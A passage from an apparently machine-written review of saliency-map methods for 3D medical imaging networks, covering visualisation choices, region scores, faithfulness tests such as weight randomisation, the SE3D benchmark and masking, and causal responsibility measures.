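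The single P4 study, *Respond-CAM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), used simulated images of large molecules, like those electron cryo-tomography records inside cells, and involved no patients. Each image was a cube of 40 × 40 × 40 voxels. The figures show each map as a projected surface with the matching slices underneath. A surface view is easy to read here because each cube contains a single molecule with nothing in front of it. In a chest CT, ribs, heart and blood vessels block the view.

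Respond-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. Instead of a plain average of the gradients, it uses an average weighted by the feature values:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sum_{h,w,d} A^k_{hwd}\,\dfrac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{hwd}}}{\sum_{h,w,d} A^k_{hwd}}$$

With these weights, the map's values add up to roughly the class score. Zhao and colleagues checked this by ranking the 23 molecule types by the sum of their maps and comparing that with the network's own ranking. On noisy images, the agreement for one network was 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.12 for Grad-CAM. However, a map can have the correct total and still highlight the wrong place. In the earlier example with one cell over the lung and one over the heart, Respond-CAM's map adds up to the correct total of 8, but about 6.7 of that still falls on the heart.

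### Slices, surfaces and sliders

Slice overlays are familiar to radiologists and show fine detail within each slice, but readers see only the slices the researchers choose. *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models*, for example, shows every 20th horizontal slice of its maps, six in total. A highlighted structure up to 19 slices tall could fall between two of them and not appear.

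A 3D view shows the whole extent of the map, but its appearance depends on settings unrelated to the model. One such setting is the threshold for an isosurface, a shell that software draws through all points where the map has a chosen value. Suppose a map's value falls evenly from 1 at the centre of a lesion to 0 at a distance of 20 mm. With a threshold of 0.75, the shell encloses about 0.5 cubic centimetres. With a threshold of 0.25, it encloses about 14 cubic centimetres, or 27 times as much. On a flat slice through the centre, the same change enlarges the highlighted area only ninefold.

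Volume rendering avoids a single cut-off by giving every voxel a colour and an opacity and combining them along each line of sight. With high opacity, a hot spot near the viewer hides the one behind it, while with low opacity the two blend and can look like one stronger spot until the viewer rotates the volume. An expert interviewed for *Finding Nano-Ötzi* (2021), which visualises electron cryo-tomography scans, considered common volume rendering unsuitable for such data and mostly used methods based on transparency. This is one person's opinion about raw scans, but saliency maps can also be noisy. Bhati and colleagues recommend 3D views as a supplement to slices.

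Flat views also depend on thresholds, which researchers choose very differently. Böhle and colleagues coloured values above the 50th percentile in their group averages, but only those above the 90th percentile in individual patients. *A deep learning model for brain age prediction* displays only 1% of its saliency maps. A percentile calculated separately for each map always leaves something coloured, even if the model found almost no evidence. Böhle and colleagues avoided this by measuring every map against the average Alzheimer's patient, so a healthy person's map could stay mostly dark.

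Rescaling can create an object that isn't in the data. *MRI-based deep learning can discriminate between temporal lobe epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease* stacked activation maps from separate slices into a 3D brain, rescaled each slice from 0 to 1 and kept the values above 0.75. The rescaling makes the highest value in every slice 1, so every slice adds something to the 3D shape, however weak its original activations were.

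An interactive viewer can solve some of these problems without a 3D rendering. *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* (Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues, 2021) describes one built for a network that detects Alzheimer's disease on MRI. It shows three linked slices and has sliders for the threshold and the transparency. A curve beside the slice selector plots the total relevance in each slice, so the reader knows where to look. Clicking on a spot shows the name of the brain region. Another slider removes small clusters of highlighted voxels to reduce noise, but it could also remove a real finding. For example, a 6 mm lesion fills only about 34 voxels at the viewer's resolution of 1.5 mm.

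### Scoring regions instead of voxels

The best fix that still uses saliency maps is to score named anatomical regions instead of showing every voxel. For brain MRI, software first aligns the scan with a standard brain. It then adds up the map's values in each region, using an atlas that assigns each voxel of the standard brain to a region.

A plain sum favours large regions. Böhle and colleagues found that it closely followed region size, so they added two other scores. If $R_i$ is the relevance of voxel $i$ and region $B$ contains $|B|$ voxels, the three scores are:

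$$\text{sum} = \sum_{i \in B} R_i, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{sum}}{|B|}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{\text{sum}}{\text{average sum in healthy people}}$$

Sum, density and gain can rank the same regions differently. Suppose one region has 4,000 voxels and a sum of 40, while another has 1,000 voxels and a sum of 20. The first has the higher sum and the second has the higher density. If healthy people average 40 in the first region and 5 in the second, dividing each sum by the healthy average gives gains of 1 and 4. In the patients the network classified correctly, the regions with the highest gain included the hippocampus and the amygdala, which Alzheimer's disease is known to affect. But gain was the least stable score. Its ten highest regions changed considerably when the researchers changed the parameter $\beta$ in relevance propagation, because higher values of $\beta$ leave very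 little relevance in healthy people, and gain is calculated by dividing by that relevance.

Region scores can reduce a coloured volume to a short table. *Deep transfer learning of structural magnetic resonance imaging fused with blood parameters* ranks 45 brain regions by their Grad-CAM importance for predicting age. The amygdala comes first with 1.00, followed by the pallidum with 0.99, and the hippocampus is fifth with 0.89. The table is easy to read, but its two-decimal scores are only as precise as the map behind them. The amygdala has 948 voxels in that table, while a Grad-CAM cell in the earlier 128-voxel example covers 4,096. A map that coarse could not separate the amygdala from its neighbours.

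### Region scores for models that outline organs

Segmentation models, which outline organs or tumours, need region scores even more than classifiers do. They assign a label to every voxel, and each label can have its own saliency map. With 17 labels, the maps for one patient's scan of 512 × 512 × 512 voxels contain over two billion values.

Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models*, reduce these to a 17 × 17 table. For each label, such as "aorta", they add up the model's scores over all voxels that it labelled as aorta and compute a saliency map for this total. They then calculate what share of the map falls in each region:

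$$e_{b \to a} = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} |R_i^a|}{\sum_i |R_i^a|}$$

Here $R_i^a$ is the value of voxel $i$ in the map for label $a$. If 30% of the map for the pulmonary vein lies in the heart, the score from heart to pulmonary vein is 0.3. Averaging the tables over many patients gives an overview of the model.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared several saliency methods on chest CT to choose one for the first step. They measured faithfulness by removing sets of voxels and correlating the drop in the model's output with the values the map gave those voxels. On 32 public scans, plain gradients scored 0.38 and took 12 seconds. Integrated Gradients scored 0.21 and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the scan, scored 0.33. Both took about three and a half minutes. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking combinations of regions, scored 0.16 with organs as the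 regions and 0.04 with cubes, which took 71 minutes. The test may be unfair to KernelSHAP, because it removes individual voxels while KernelSHAP gives every voxel in a region the same value. The researchers chose SmoothGrad because adding slight noise to the scan changed the plain gradients too much.

The resulting tables showed that the model relied mostly on the ribs themselves to outline the ribs, but also used the heart and lungs to outline the pulmonary vein. The researchers then searched 127 hospital scans for patients with unusual region scores for the lower right lung. The most unusual cases had severe changes in or near that lung. On the public scans, segmentation accuracy for 8 of the 17 labels correlated significantly with how unusual the scores were, which suggests that region scores could sometimes warn of a poor outline when no expert outline is available.

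However, the formula does not correct for region size, so large organs such as the lungs can get a high share just because they are large. Using absolute values also hides whether a region supported the label or counted against it, unless researchers add up positive and negative values separately.

### Masking organs one combination at a time

Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, made KernelSHAP more practical by explaining only part of the outline. They trained a model on 32 whole-body CT scans to outline the lymph nodes and spleen for radiotherapy planning, then tested their explanations on eight others. The method has four steps:

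1. An expert selects the part of the model's outline that needs explaining. Software draws a box around it and enlarges the box to include all the surrounding tissue that could affect the result.
2. Software divides the box into whole organs, regular blocks, or blocks that it also splits along organ boundaries.
3. It masks many combinations of these units by setting their voxels to −1,024 Hounsfield units, the value of air, and runs the model on each altered scan.
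4. It fits a linear model to the results, which gives each unit a score for its contribution.

The segmentation model processes a scan in overlapping patches. To save time, the software reuses the cached output for any patch that a combination leaves unchanged.

To test faithfulness, Brioso and colleagues removed the highest-scoring units first, then started again with the lowest-scoring. A larger gap between the two resulting curves means the scores better separate important units from unimportant ones. The table gives the gap for two questions: what supports the original outline, and what makes the model add voxels outside it.

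| Units | Combinations | Patches reused | Time per explanation | Gap, original outline | Gap, added voxels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole organs | 1,000 | 32% | 1 h 2 min | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Regular blocks | 2,000 | 15% | 2 h 32 min | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Blocks split by organ | 2,000 | 30% | 2 h 3 min | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Regular blocks look best for the original outline, but Brioso and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair. A regular block can contain part of the spleen or lymph node that the model is outlining, and deleting the target ruins the outline without revealing much about what else the model used. Blocks split by organ did best on the added voxels. They also showed that different parts of one organ can push the result in opposite directions, which a single score for the organ would hide.

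The evidence is still thin because it comes from only eight scans and no clinicians assessed the explanations. An organ filled with air is also unlike anything in the training data. The faithfulness test used the same air value as the explanation, so it can't show whether the scores would hold up with a more realistic replacement. Even with caching, one explanation takes one to two and a half hours, so gradient-based region scores are more practical for a routine overview. Masking is worth the wait when someone needs to know how one part of an outline depends on the organs around it.

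### Which property of the region mattered

Region scores are easier to compare between patients than heat maps, and they don't depend on a viewpoint or an opacity setting. But, like the heat maps they are calculated from, they show where something mattered without identifying the property that mattered there. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that their maps cannot distinguish shrinkage from a change in shape, or show whether a pattern in one region matters only when another region also looks abnormal.

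Researchers can narrow this down by comparing region scores with measured properties. In Böhle and colleagues' study, patients with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there (a correlation of −0.56). Dyrba and colleagues found a stronger correlation of −0.87, although it ranged from −0.44 to −0.88 across ten models trained on different parts of the same data. Their network received maps of grey-matter volume instead of ordinary MRI scans, so most of what it could detect was tissue loss. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes a brain-age study in which relevance correlated strongly with several known markers of ageing, including the volume of the ventricles and the thickness of parts of the cortex. These properties tend to change together as people age, so a correlation can't show which one the network used.

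Dyrba and colleagues came closer by altering the scan of one healthy person. They halved the grey-matter values inside a 30 mm cube and moved the cube across the brain to see where simulated tissue loss raised the predicted probability of disease. The sensitive regions matched those on the relevance maps. But the total relevance was highest when the cube only just touched these regions and left a thinner strip of normal tissue behind. The cube therefore changed the apparent shape of the tissue as well as its amount, and the experiment could not fully separate the two effects.

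## Tests of whether saliency maps are accurate and faithful

Researchers can test a saliency map's localisation by comparing it with an expert's outline. To get evidence about its faithfulness, they alter the model or the scan and check whether the map and the output respond as they should. Most early medical tests used 2D images, and there are still few results on volumes.

### Early tests on chest X-rays

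In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two public sets of 2D chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. They checked whether each method's maps located the abnormality, changed when the model's weights were randomised, stayed similar across retrained copies of the same network, and stayed similar across networks of different designs. No method met all four criteria.

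The researchers measured localisation by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights, and the area combines the two over every possible cut-off for what counts as highlighted. The best method on pneumothorax was XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels. It reached 0.224, compared with 0.404 for a U-Net, a network trained directly to draw outlines. The researchers also averaged all the training outlines into one mask and used it for every patient. Although this mask contained no information about the individual patient or the model, it scored 0.142 on pneumothorax, as well as or better than most of the methods. On pneumonia it scored 0.465, higher than every method except XRAI (0.519). A map can therefore get a respectable score simply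 because a disease tends to appear in the same part of the image.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of ten kinds of finding, and a separate group outlined them again to show how well experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best saliency method, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's, and its peak fell inside them 29.4% less often. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%, and was larger for findings that were smaller or more complex in shape. Grad-CAM overlapped better than the second group on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material).

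The model recognised support devices such as tubes with an AUC of 0.969, but the saliency map's peak landed on the device in only 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether the model or the saliency method causes the poor localisation.

### Randomising the model's weights

A simple check can at least expose methods whose maps don't depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random ones, starting at the output and working down to the input. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. A network with random weights has learned nothing about the task, so a map that barely changes can't be explaining what the trained network learned.

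"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested networks trained on shuffled labels. They memorised those labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. If a saliency map of a CT scan looked the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map would not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

On photographs and small pictures of digits and clothing, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that involves no training. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, a bird was still recognisable in its maps, but the positive and negative values had become unrelated to the original ones.

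Later studies disagreed with some of these results. Arun and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test on chest X-rays, while XRAI, their best method for localisation, failed. Their criterion for passing may explain part of the disagreement. A method passed if randomisation changed its maps at least as much as they differed between two patients, and chest X-rays look much more alike than photographs do. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label.

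Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the check for ranking methods. Researchers often compare maps $A$ and $B$ with the structural similarity index, which includes this factor:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method returned new random noise every time, the covariance and the similarity would both be about zero, so the method would pass with a nearly perfect score while explaining nothing. Plain gradients tend to be noisy, which gives them an advantage in this check.

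Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the upper layers changes a network less than one might expect. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain background, no upper layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. In a network with skip connections, the class scores stayed correlated after the researchers randomised a layer. When they covered parts of photographs instead, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly outperformed plain gradients, which do better under randomisation. The randomisation check is a good reason to reject a method whose maps never respond to the weights, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

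### SE3D: overlap scores on true volumes

*SE3D* (2024) is a benchmark for saliency maps from 3D networks. Its main measure is intersection over union (IoU), which for two regions $A$ and $B$ is:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

3D box accuracy compares a box around the true object with a box around the largest connected piece of the map above a cut-off. The map succeeds if the IoU of the two boxes is at least 0.5. A second version considers every connected piece and averages the results for IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The benchmark also reports average precision per voxel and the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a single cut-off. The box and F1 scores each use the most favourable cut-off, so they are somewhat generous.

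A suitable dataset needs scans with and without the object, plus an outline wherever the object is present. The researchers made five:

- single chairs or tables from computer models, in cubes of 32 voxels per side
- an aeroplane or a bench next to an unrelated object, where only the aeroplane or bench determines the label
- chairs or tables cut out of real 3D scans of rooms
- the same chairs or tables with some of their surroundings
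- brain scans split into left and right halves, where the model has to decide whether a half contains a tumour

The brain scans come from BraTS, a public collection of about 300 tumour scans. *SE3D* calls them CT, but they are MRI, and the four channels are different types of MRI. The researchers removed halves in which a tumour filled less than 0.3% of the volume. They also tried CT scans of kidneys and lungs but could not train good enough classifiers, so BraTS is the only medical dataset.

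They tested Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, Respond-CAM, Grad-CAM++ (a variant that weights each cell's gradient separately) and Saliency Tubes, a method originally made for video.

| Method | Single objects | Room objects, cut out | Room objects, with surroundings | Brain tumours | Average precision, brain tumours | Heat in the correct half, paired objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 75% |
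| Grad-CAM++ | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 73% |
| HiResCAM | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 71% |
| Respond-CAM | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 79% |
| Saliency Tubes | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 74% |

The first four numeric columns give 3D box accuracy. On brain tumours, Saliency Tubes produced a box that overlapped the true one well enough in 19% of cases, and the other four methods never did. With the looser thresholds, Saliency Tubes reached 0.21 and the other four stayed at 0.00. In the test with paired objects, the classifier was 97% accurate, but about a quarter of the heat fell in the half with the irrelevant object. A map with no information would have put 50% of the heat there.

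Coarse cells probably don't fully explain the zeros. A half-brain measures 240 × 120 × 155 voxels, and the smallest tumours in the set fill about 13,400 of them. If each of the networks' three convolutional blocks halves the resolution along each axis, a cell covers 512 voxels, far fewer than the smallest tumour.

The model may be partly responsible. The tumour classifier was about 80% accurate, compared with at least 92% for the others, and the researchers computed every map for the correct class, even when the model had chosen the wrong one. A large tumour also pushes neighbouring tissue aside, and a model could detect that displacement without using anything inside the tumour's outline. *SE3D* measures localisation, so these results cannot show that the maps misrepresent the model.

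*SE3D*'s ranking of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM is hard to interpret. On the objects cut out of rooms, Grad-CAM scores 0.39 and HiResCAM scores 0.00. The networks end in average pooling and one fully connected layer, so if the maps use the features that go directly into that pooling, the gradient is the same in every cell and the two methods should give identical maps apart from negative values. The maps may instead come from a layer before another pooling step, or the code for the two methods may differ in some other way.

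*SE3D* also concludes that methods designed for 3D generally do better. Saliency Tubes provides most of the evidence for this, since Respond-CAM, also designed for 3D, had the lowest average precision on tumours.

### Are maps really worse on volumes than on flat images?

*SE3D* contrasts its scores with results on photographs, where popular methods reach a box accuracy of 0.78 for birds and an average precision of 0.63 for everyday objects. The difference is partly due to geometry, and the paper calls it worrying even though it acknowledges that the benchmarks are not directly comparable.

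Suppose a map's box has the right size but sits too far along each axis by a sixth of its side. The two boxes then share 5/6 of their length in each direction:

$$\text{IoU}_{2D} = \frac{(5/6)^2}{2 - (5/6)^2} \approx 0.53 \qquad \text{IoU}_{3D} = \frac{(5/6)^3}{2 - (5/6)^3} \approx 0.41$$

The flat box passes the 0.5 threshold and the 3D box fails, although the error along each axis is the same. *SE3D* mentions this effect on box scores but describes average precision and F1 as unaffected by the extra dimension. That isn't quite right, because the average precision of a random map is roughly the share of the image or volume that the object fills. An object that spans a fifth of each side fills 4% of a flat image and 0.8% of a volume, so a random map's average precision drops from about 0.04 to 0.008.

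An average precision of 0.12 can therefore be better than it looks. If the average tumour filled 2% of its half-brain, Saliency Tubes would score six times chance, whereas a score of 0.63 on photographs would be only about twice chance if objects filled 30% of the picture. These shares are illustrative, and a fair comparison needs the real ones. Arun and colleagues' average mask would be an even better baseline, because tumours are more common in some parts of the volume than in others.

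Geometry only partly explains the maps' poor scores. On the single chairs and tables, Grad-CAM++ and Respond-CAM captured the entire object at their best cut-offs, but only 9% to 10% of the voxels they highlighted belonged to it. Highlighting the whole cube would give about the same result if the object filled a tenth of it. *SE3D* also scored the tumour maps slice by slice with the flat measures, and no method scored above 0.12 in box accuracy. The researchers note that these measures can be unfair to irregular objects, which may cover only a few voxels in some slices.

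The saliency maps localised poorly on these volumes, but the results do not establish that the third dimension was the cause. A direct test would be to train comparable 2D and 3D networks to similar accuracy on the same scans, then report how much better than chance each map localises.

### Removing patches from breast MRI

Deletion and insertion tests do not need an outline. In a deletion test, researchers remove patches from the scan, from most to least salient, and record the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, which makes the area under the confidence curve small. An insertion test starts with an empty scan and restores the patches in the same order, so a larger area is better. In both of these perturbation tests, researchers must decide what to put in place of a removed patch.

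Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined how much that decision matters. They used the slice-and-transformer design of Müller-Franzes and colleagues to sort breast MRI into no lesion, benign and malignant, and tested seven saliency methods on 116 samples. They removed patches in four ways:

- Black masking replaces a patch with a value far below anything in the test scans (−10 after rescaling).
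- White masking uses a value far above anything in them (+10).
- Minimum-intensity masking uses the darkest value in the same scan.
- Attention masking changes no brightness values and instead stops the transformer from using the patch at all.

The table gives deletion scores for the methods that explain a particular class. Lower scores are better, and the first row gives the score for removal in random order.

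| Order of removal | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout, Grad-SAM and GMAR all combine attention weights with gradients. The same Grad-CAM maps score differently against a random order depending on the masking method. Under black masking, Grad-CAM scores 0.347 and a random order scores 0.355, where lower is better, and the confidence intervals overlap. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM is clearly better than random, at 0.336 compared with 0.512.

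Grad-CAM's score is nearly the same in both columns, but random removal does much more damage with black masking. The model was never given a patch as dark as the black ones, so a few of them can disrupt its output wherever they lie. A model that gave the same three probabilities for every scan would average about one third across the three classes, because the probabilities add up to 1. All the black-masking scores are barely above that, between 0.346 and 0.358. The black patches seem to have disrupted the model's output so early that the order of removal no longer mattered. With attention masking, removing random patches did much less damage, so a good map could score clearly better than random removal.

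The same problem affects other perturbation tests on volumes, including the one in which Brioso and colleagues filled organs with air. Attention masking is the cleanest of Poolpol and colleagues' four options, but it works only in transformers. For other networks, testers can use a milder filler, such as Binder and colleagues' blurred copy of the image. Another approach removes the highlighted pixels from the training images and retrains the model. However, the retrained model may learn to use different evidence, so its accuracy doesn't directly show what the original model relied on.

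Which method scores best also depends on the test. With attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied on deletion. Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on insertion (0.637 to 0.621), and Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30% of deletions. Their confidence intervals overlap on all three measures, so these results don't show which is better. HiResCAM was clearly worse than Grad-CAM on deletion. Draelos and Carin's proof that HiResCAM is faithful does not extend to this transformer.

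Plain attention maps are the same for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues compared them with gradient-based maps averaged over all three classes. Averaging worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 for attention from the last layer. Grad-CAM's advantage therefore depended on knowing which class to explain.

In the malignant example shown, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, and Grad-CAM produced the most diffuse map. Grad-CAM still had one of the two best deletion scores over the test set. A radiologist choosing the neatest map would probably have picked a different method.

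The model was weak, classifying 57% of cases correctly with an AUC of 0.73 and detecting 53% of the malignant ones. A better model might rely on different evidence and respond differently to missing patches, so the ranking may not hold for it, even though Poolpol and colleagues are right by definition that an explanation should reflect a model's reasoning regardless of its accuracy. Small differences also deserve caution because GMAR's score under attention masking is 0.412 in one of the study's tables and 0.445 in another. The large difference between black and attention masking is much harder to dismiss.

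### Brain disorders with no outline to check

Many psychiatric disorders change the brain subtly and in several places, so there is no lesion to outline. In *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026) used a more basic requirement, that most of the heat should fall inside the brain. They trained seven 3D network designs on MRI scans of 101 patients with schizophrenia and 91 healthy people. All seven were more than 70% accurate on average, with no significant difference between them, but their Grad-CAM maps looked very different. Four of the designs failed the requirement, with more than half of the heat outside the brain.

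Jelitzki and colleagues then compared where the maps were centred. They excluded one more design because its maps for patients and healthy people had nearly the same centre. The remaining two highlighted frontal regions, which earlier research had linked to schizophrenia. But when they took the 1% of voxels that best separated patients from healthy people in each design, the two sets did not overlap. They found shared regions only after relaxing the threshold.

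They suggest that implausible maps might be a sign of memorised data. Grad-CAM's coarse cells or its averaging could also produce such maps. Retesting the same networks on scans with everything outside the brain removed would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy stayed the same, the highlighting outside the brain was probably misleading. If it fell, the networks may have used the background, although the altered scans could also have confused them.

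*Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (2022) compared three saliency methods with a map of the brain changes reported in 77 earlier studies of Alzheimer's disease and found that the methods highlighted many of the same regions. The comparison used the amount of smoothing that gave each method its best overlap, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. One of the three methods, Guided Grad-CAM, failed Adebayo and colleagues' checks. Agreement with known disease patterns makes a map more plausible, but the network could still have used only some of those regions, or something else that changes with them.

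Saliency maps for tumours are easier to check because experts can outline the tumour. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) compared maps from three methods with tumour outlines on brain MRI images, using a network designed for 2D images. Grad-CAM++ gave more focused maps than Grad-CAM. On *SE3D*'s brain volumes, Grad-CAM++ also had slightly higher average precision (0.09 versus 0.06), but neither method produced an acceptable 3D box. Time-resolved scans would also need a score for whether the map marks the right moment.

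### Can a map reveal a wrong answer?

An imperfect saliency map might still be useful to hospitals if it looked odd whenever the model was wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on 2D chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer at one American hospital and tested both there, at a second American hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, and between 47% and 66% of the findings it reported at each site were false alarms.

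The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heat inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers half the image and has 80% of the heat, $E$ is 1.6. A map with evenly spread heat has an $E$ of 1. The AUC measures how well $E$ separates correct findings from false alarms. At the training hospital, it was 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer. The model's confidence, measured as the distance from its decision threshold, had AUCs of 0.646 and 0.660. Adding $E$ to a confidence-based detector from the training hospital did not meaningfully improve the result at any site.

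In Hanoi, $E$ contained some information about the convolutional network's errors, with a score of 0.618. But the relationship was the reverse of the one the detector had learned at the training hospital, so including $E$ made the detector worse. Much of this reversal probably came from the different mix of findings at the two sites.

Both models' maps had passed the weight-randomisation check, so they depended on what the models had learned, but they still did not reveal when the models were wrong. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm usually comes from strong evidence inside the chest, just like a correct finding. A faithful map can therefore look reasonable even when the model is wrong.

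The study used only one, rather coarse summary of each map. A CT volume contains many more organs in which the map could be wrong, so a score for each organ might work better. It would need the same comparison with the model's confidence, since confidence requires no extra computation.

### Training a model to produce better maps

One response to these results is to train the model so that its maps match expert outlines. Jelitzki and colleagues suggest adding a score for the saliency map to the training objective. A simple version looks like this:

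$$\text{Loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda \sum_{i \notin M} |R_i|$$

Here $M$ is the region where the evidence should be, $R_i$ is the saliency of voxel $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises saliency outside $M$. Draelos and Carin used a related penalty on chest CT volumes, with HiResCAM as the saliency method. Their regions were whole organs, which software identified with the help of radiology reports, so no expert had to outline every lesion. The maps matched the correct organs better after this training.

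Whether penalizing heat outside the lung also changes which regions the model relies on depends on how the saliency method works. Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells, and its score depends only on the heart cell although the abnormality is in the lung. The feature values are 10 in the lung and 2 in the heart, and the gradients are 0 and 4. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature value by the average gradient, 2, so the lung gets 20 and the heart gets 4. Only 17% of the heat is outside the lung. If training with the penalty raises the lung's feature value to 98, that share drops to 2%, although the score still depends entirely on the heart.

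HiResCAM would give the heart 8 and the lung 0 throughout, so its penalty would push the network to stop using the heart cell. That makes HiResCAM a better basis for training, at least in networks where it is exact. The penalty could still fail, because each cell in a late layer draws on a wide area of the scan, and the network could carry information from the heart into a lung cell and use it there. A penalty based on location also can't remove a shortcut inside the permitted region, such as the chest drain in a patient with a collapsed lung.

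Better agreement with the outlines is therefore evidence of plausibility, and the training objective rewards it directly. Faithfulness needs a separate test. For example, researchers could add a small artificial mark outside the lungs to most training scans with cancer, train one model with the penalty and one without, and then add the mark to healthy patients' scans. If the mark makes the penalised model predict cancer in healthy patients, the model still uses it, even if its saliency maps don't highlight it.

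If the aim is only to show doctors where a lesion is, Arun and colleagues recommend training a segmentation or detection model instead of using a saliency map. The model's outline can be more accurate, but it is another prediction and does not explain how a classifier reached its diagnosis. Penalizing a classifier when its saliency map falls outside an outline can also hide a useful warning. In Tinauer and colleagues' Alzheimer's maps, for example, such a penalty could have moved the highlighted area from the edge of the brain into the hippocampus without changing what the networks had learned.

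## Testing causes by changing the scan

Researchers can explain a model's answer by hiding or redrawing part of the scan, running the trained model again and checking whether the answer changes. If nothing else changed between the two runs, the edit caused the difference. It is much harder to tell which property of the edit was responsible. If the answer changes when a black box covers a lesion, the cause could be the missing lesion or the box itself.

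### Three lesions and no cause

Suppose a model predicts disease if at least one of three lesions is visible, and a patient has all three. Hiding any one of them doesn't change the prediction, so occlusion gives every lesion a score of zero.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, describe the same problem in an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, so on the simplest definition of a cause, nobody's vote caused the victory. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, solve this with a definition of an "actual cause" that also considers what would happen if other things were different. Simplified, it has three conditions:

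1. The cause and the outcome both really happened.
2. There is some set of other changes after which the outcome depends on the cause. While the cause is present, these changes must leave the outcome as it was.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

Each lesion meets these conditions. If the other two are hidden, the model still reports disease, and hiding the third then reverses the answer. Chockler and Halpern turn this into a number called responsibility:

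$$r = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before this part decides the outcome. Anything that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote has a responsibility of 1. For each of the three lesions, $k$ is 2 and the responsibility is 1/3.

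Shapley values also give each lesion 1/3 here, but the two measures differ for other models. The table shows what each would give if lesions A, B and C were all visible:

| The model reports disease if it sees | Occlusion | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one lesion | 0 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Any two lesions | 0 each | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| All three lesions | 1 each | 1 each | 1/3 each |
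| A alone, or B and C together | 0 each | 1/2 each | A 2/3, B and C 1/6 each |

Shapley values divide the output among the parts, so they always add up to it. Responsibility measures how close each part is to being decisive, and its values need not add up to any particular total. In the last row, lesion A is enough for the diagnosis and lesion B is not, but they have the same responsibility because one other change would make either of them decisive.

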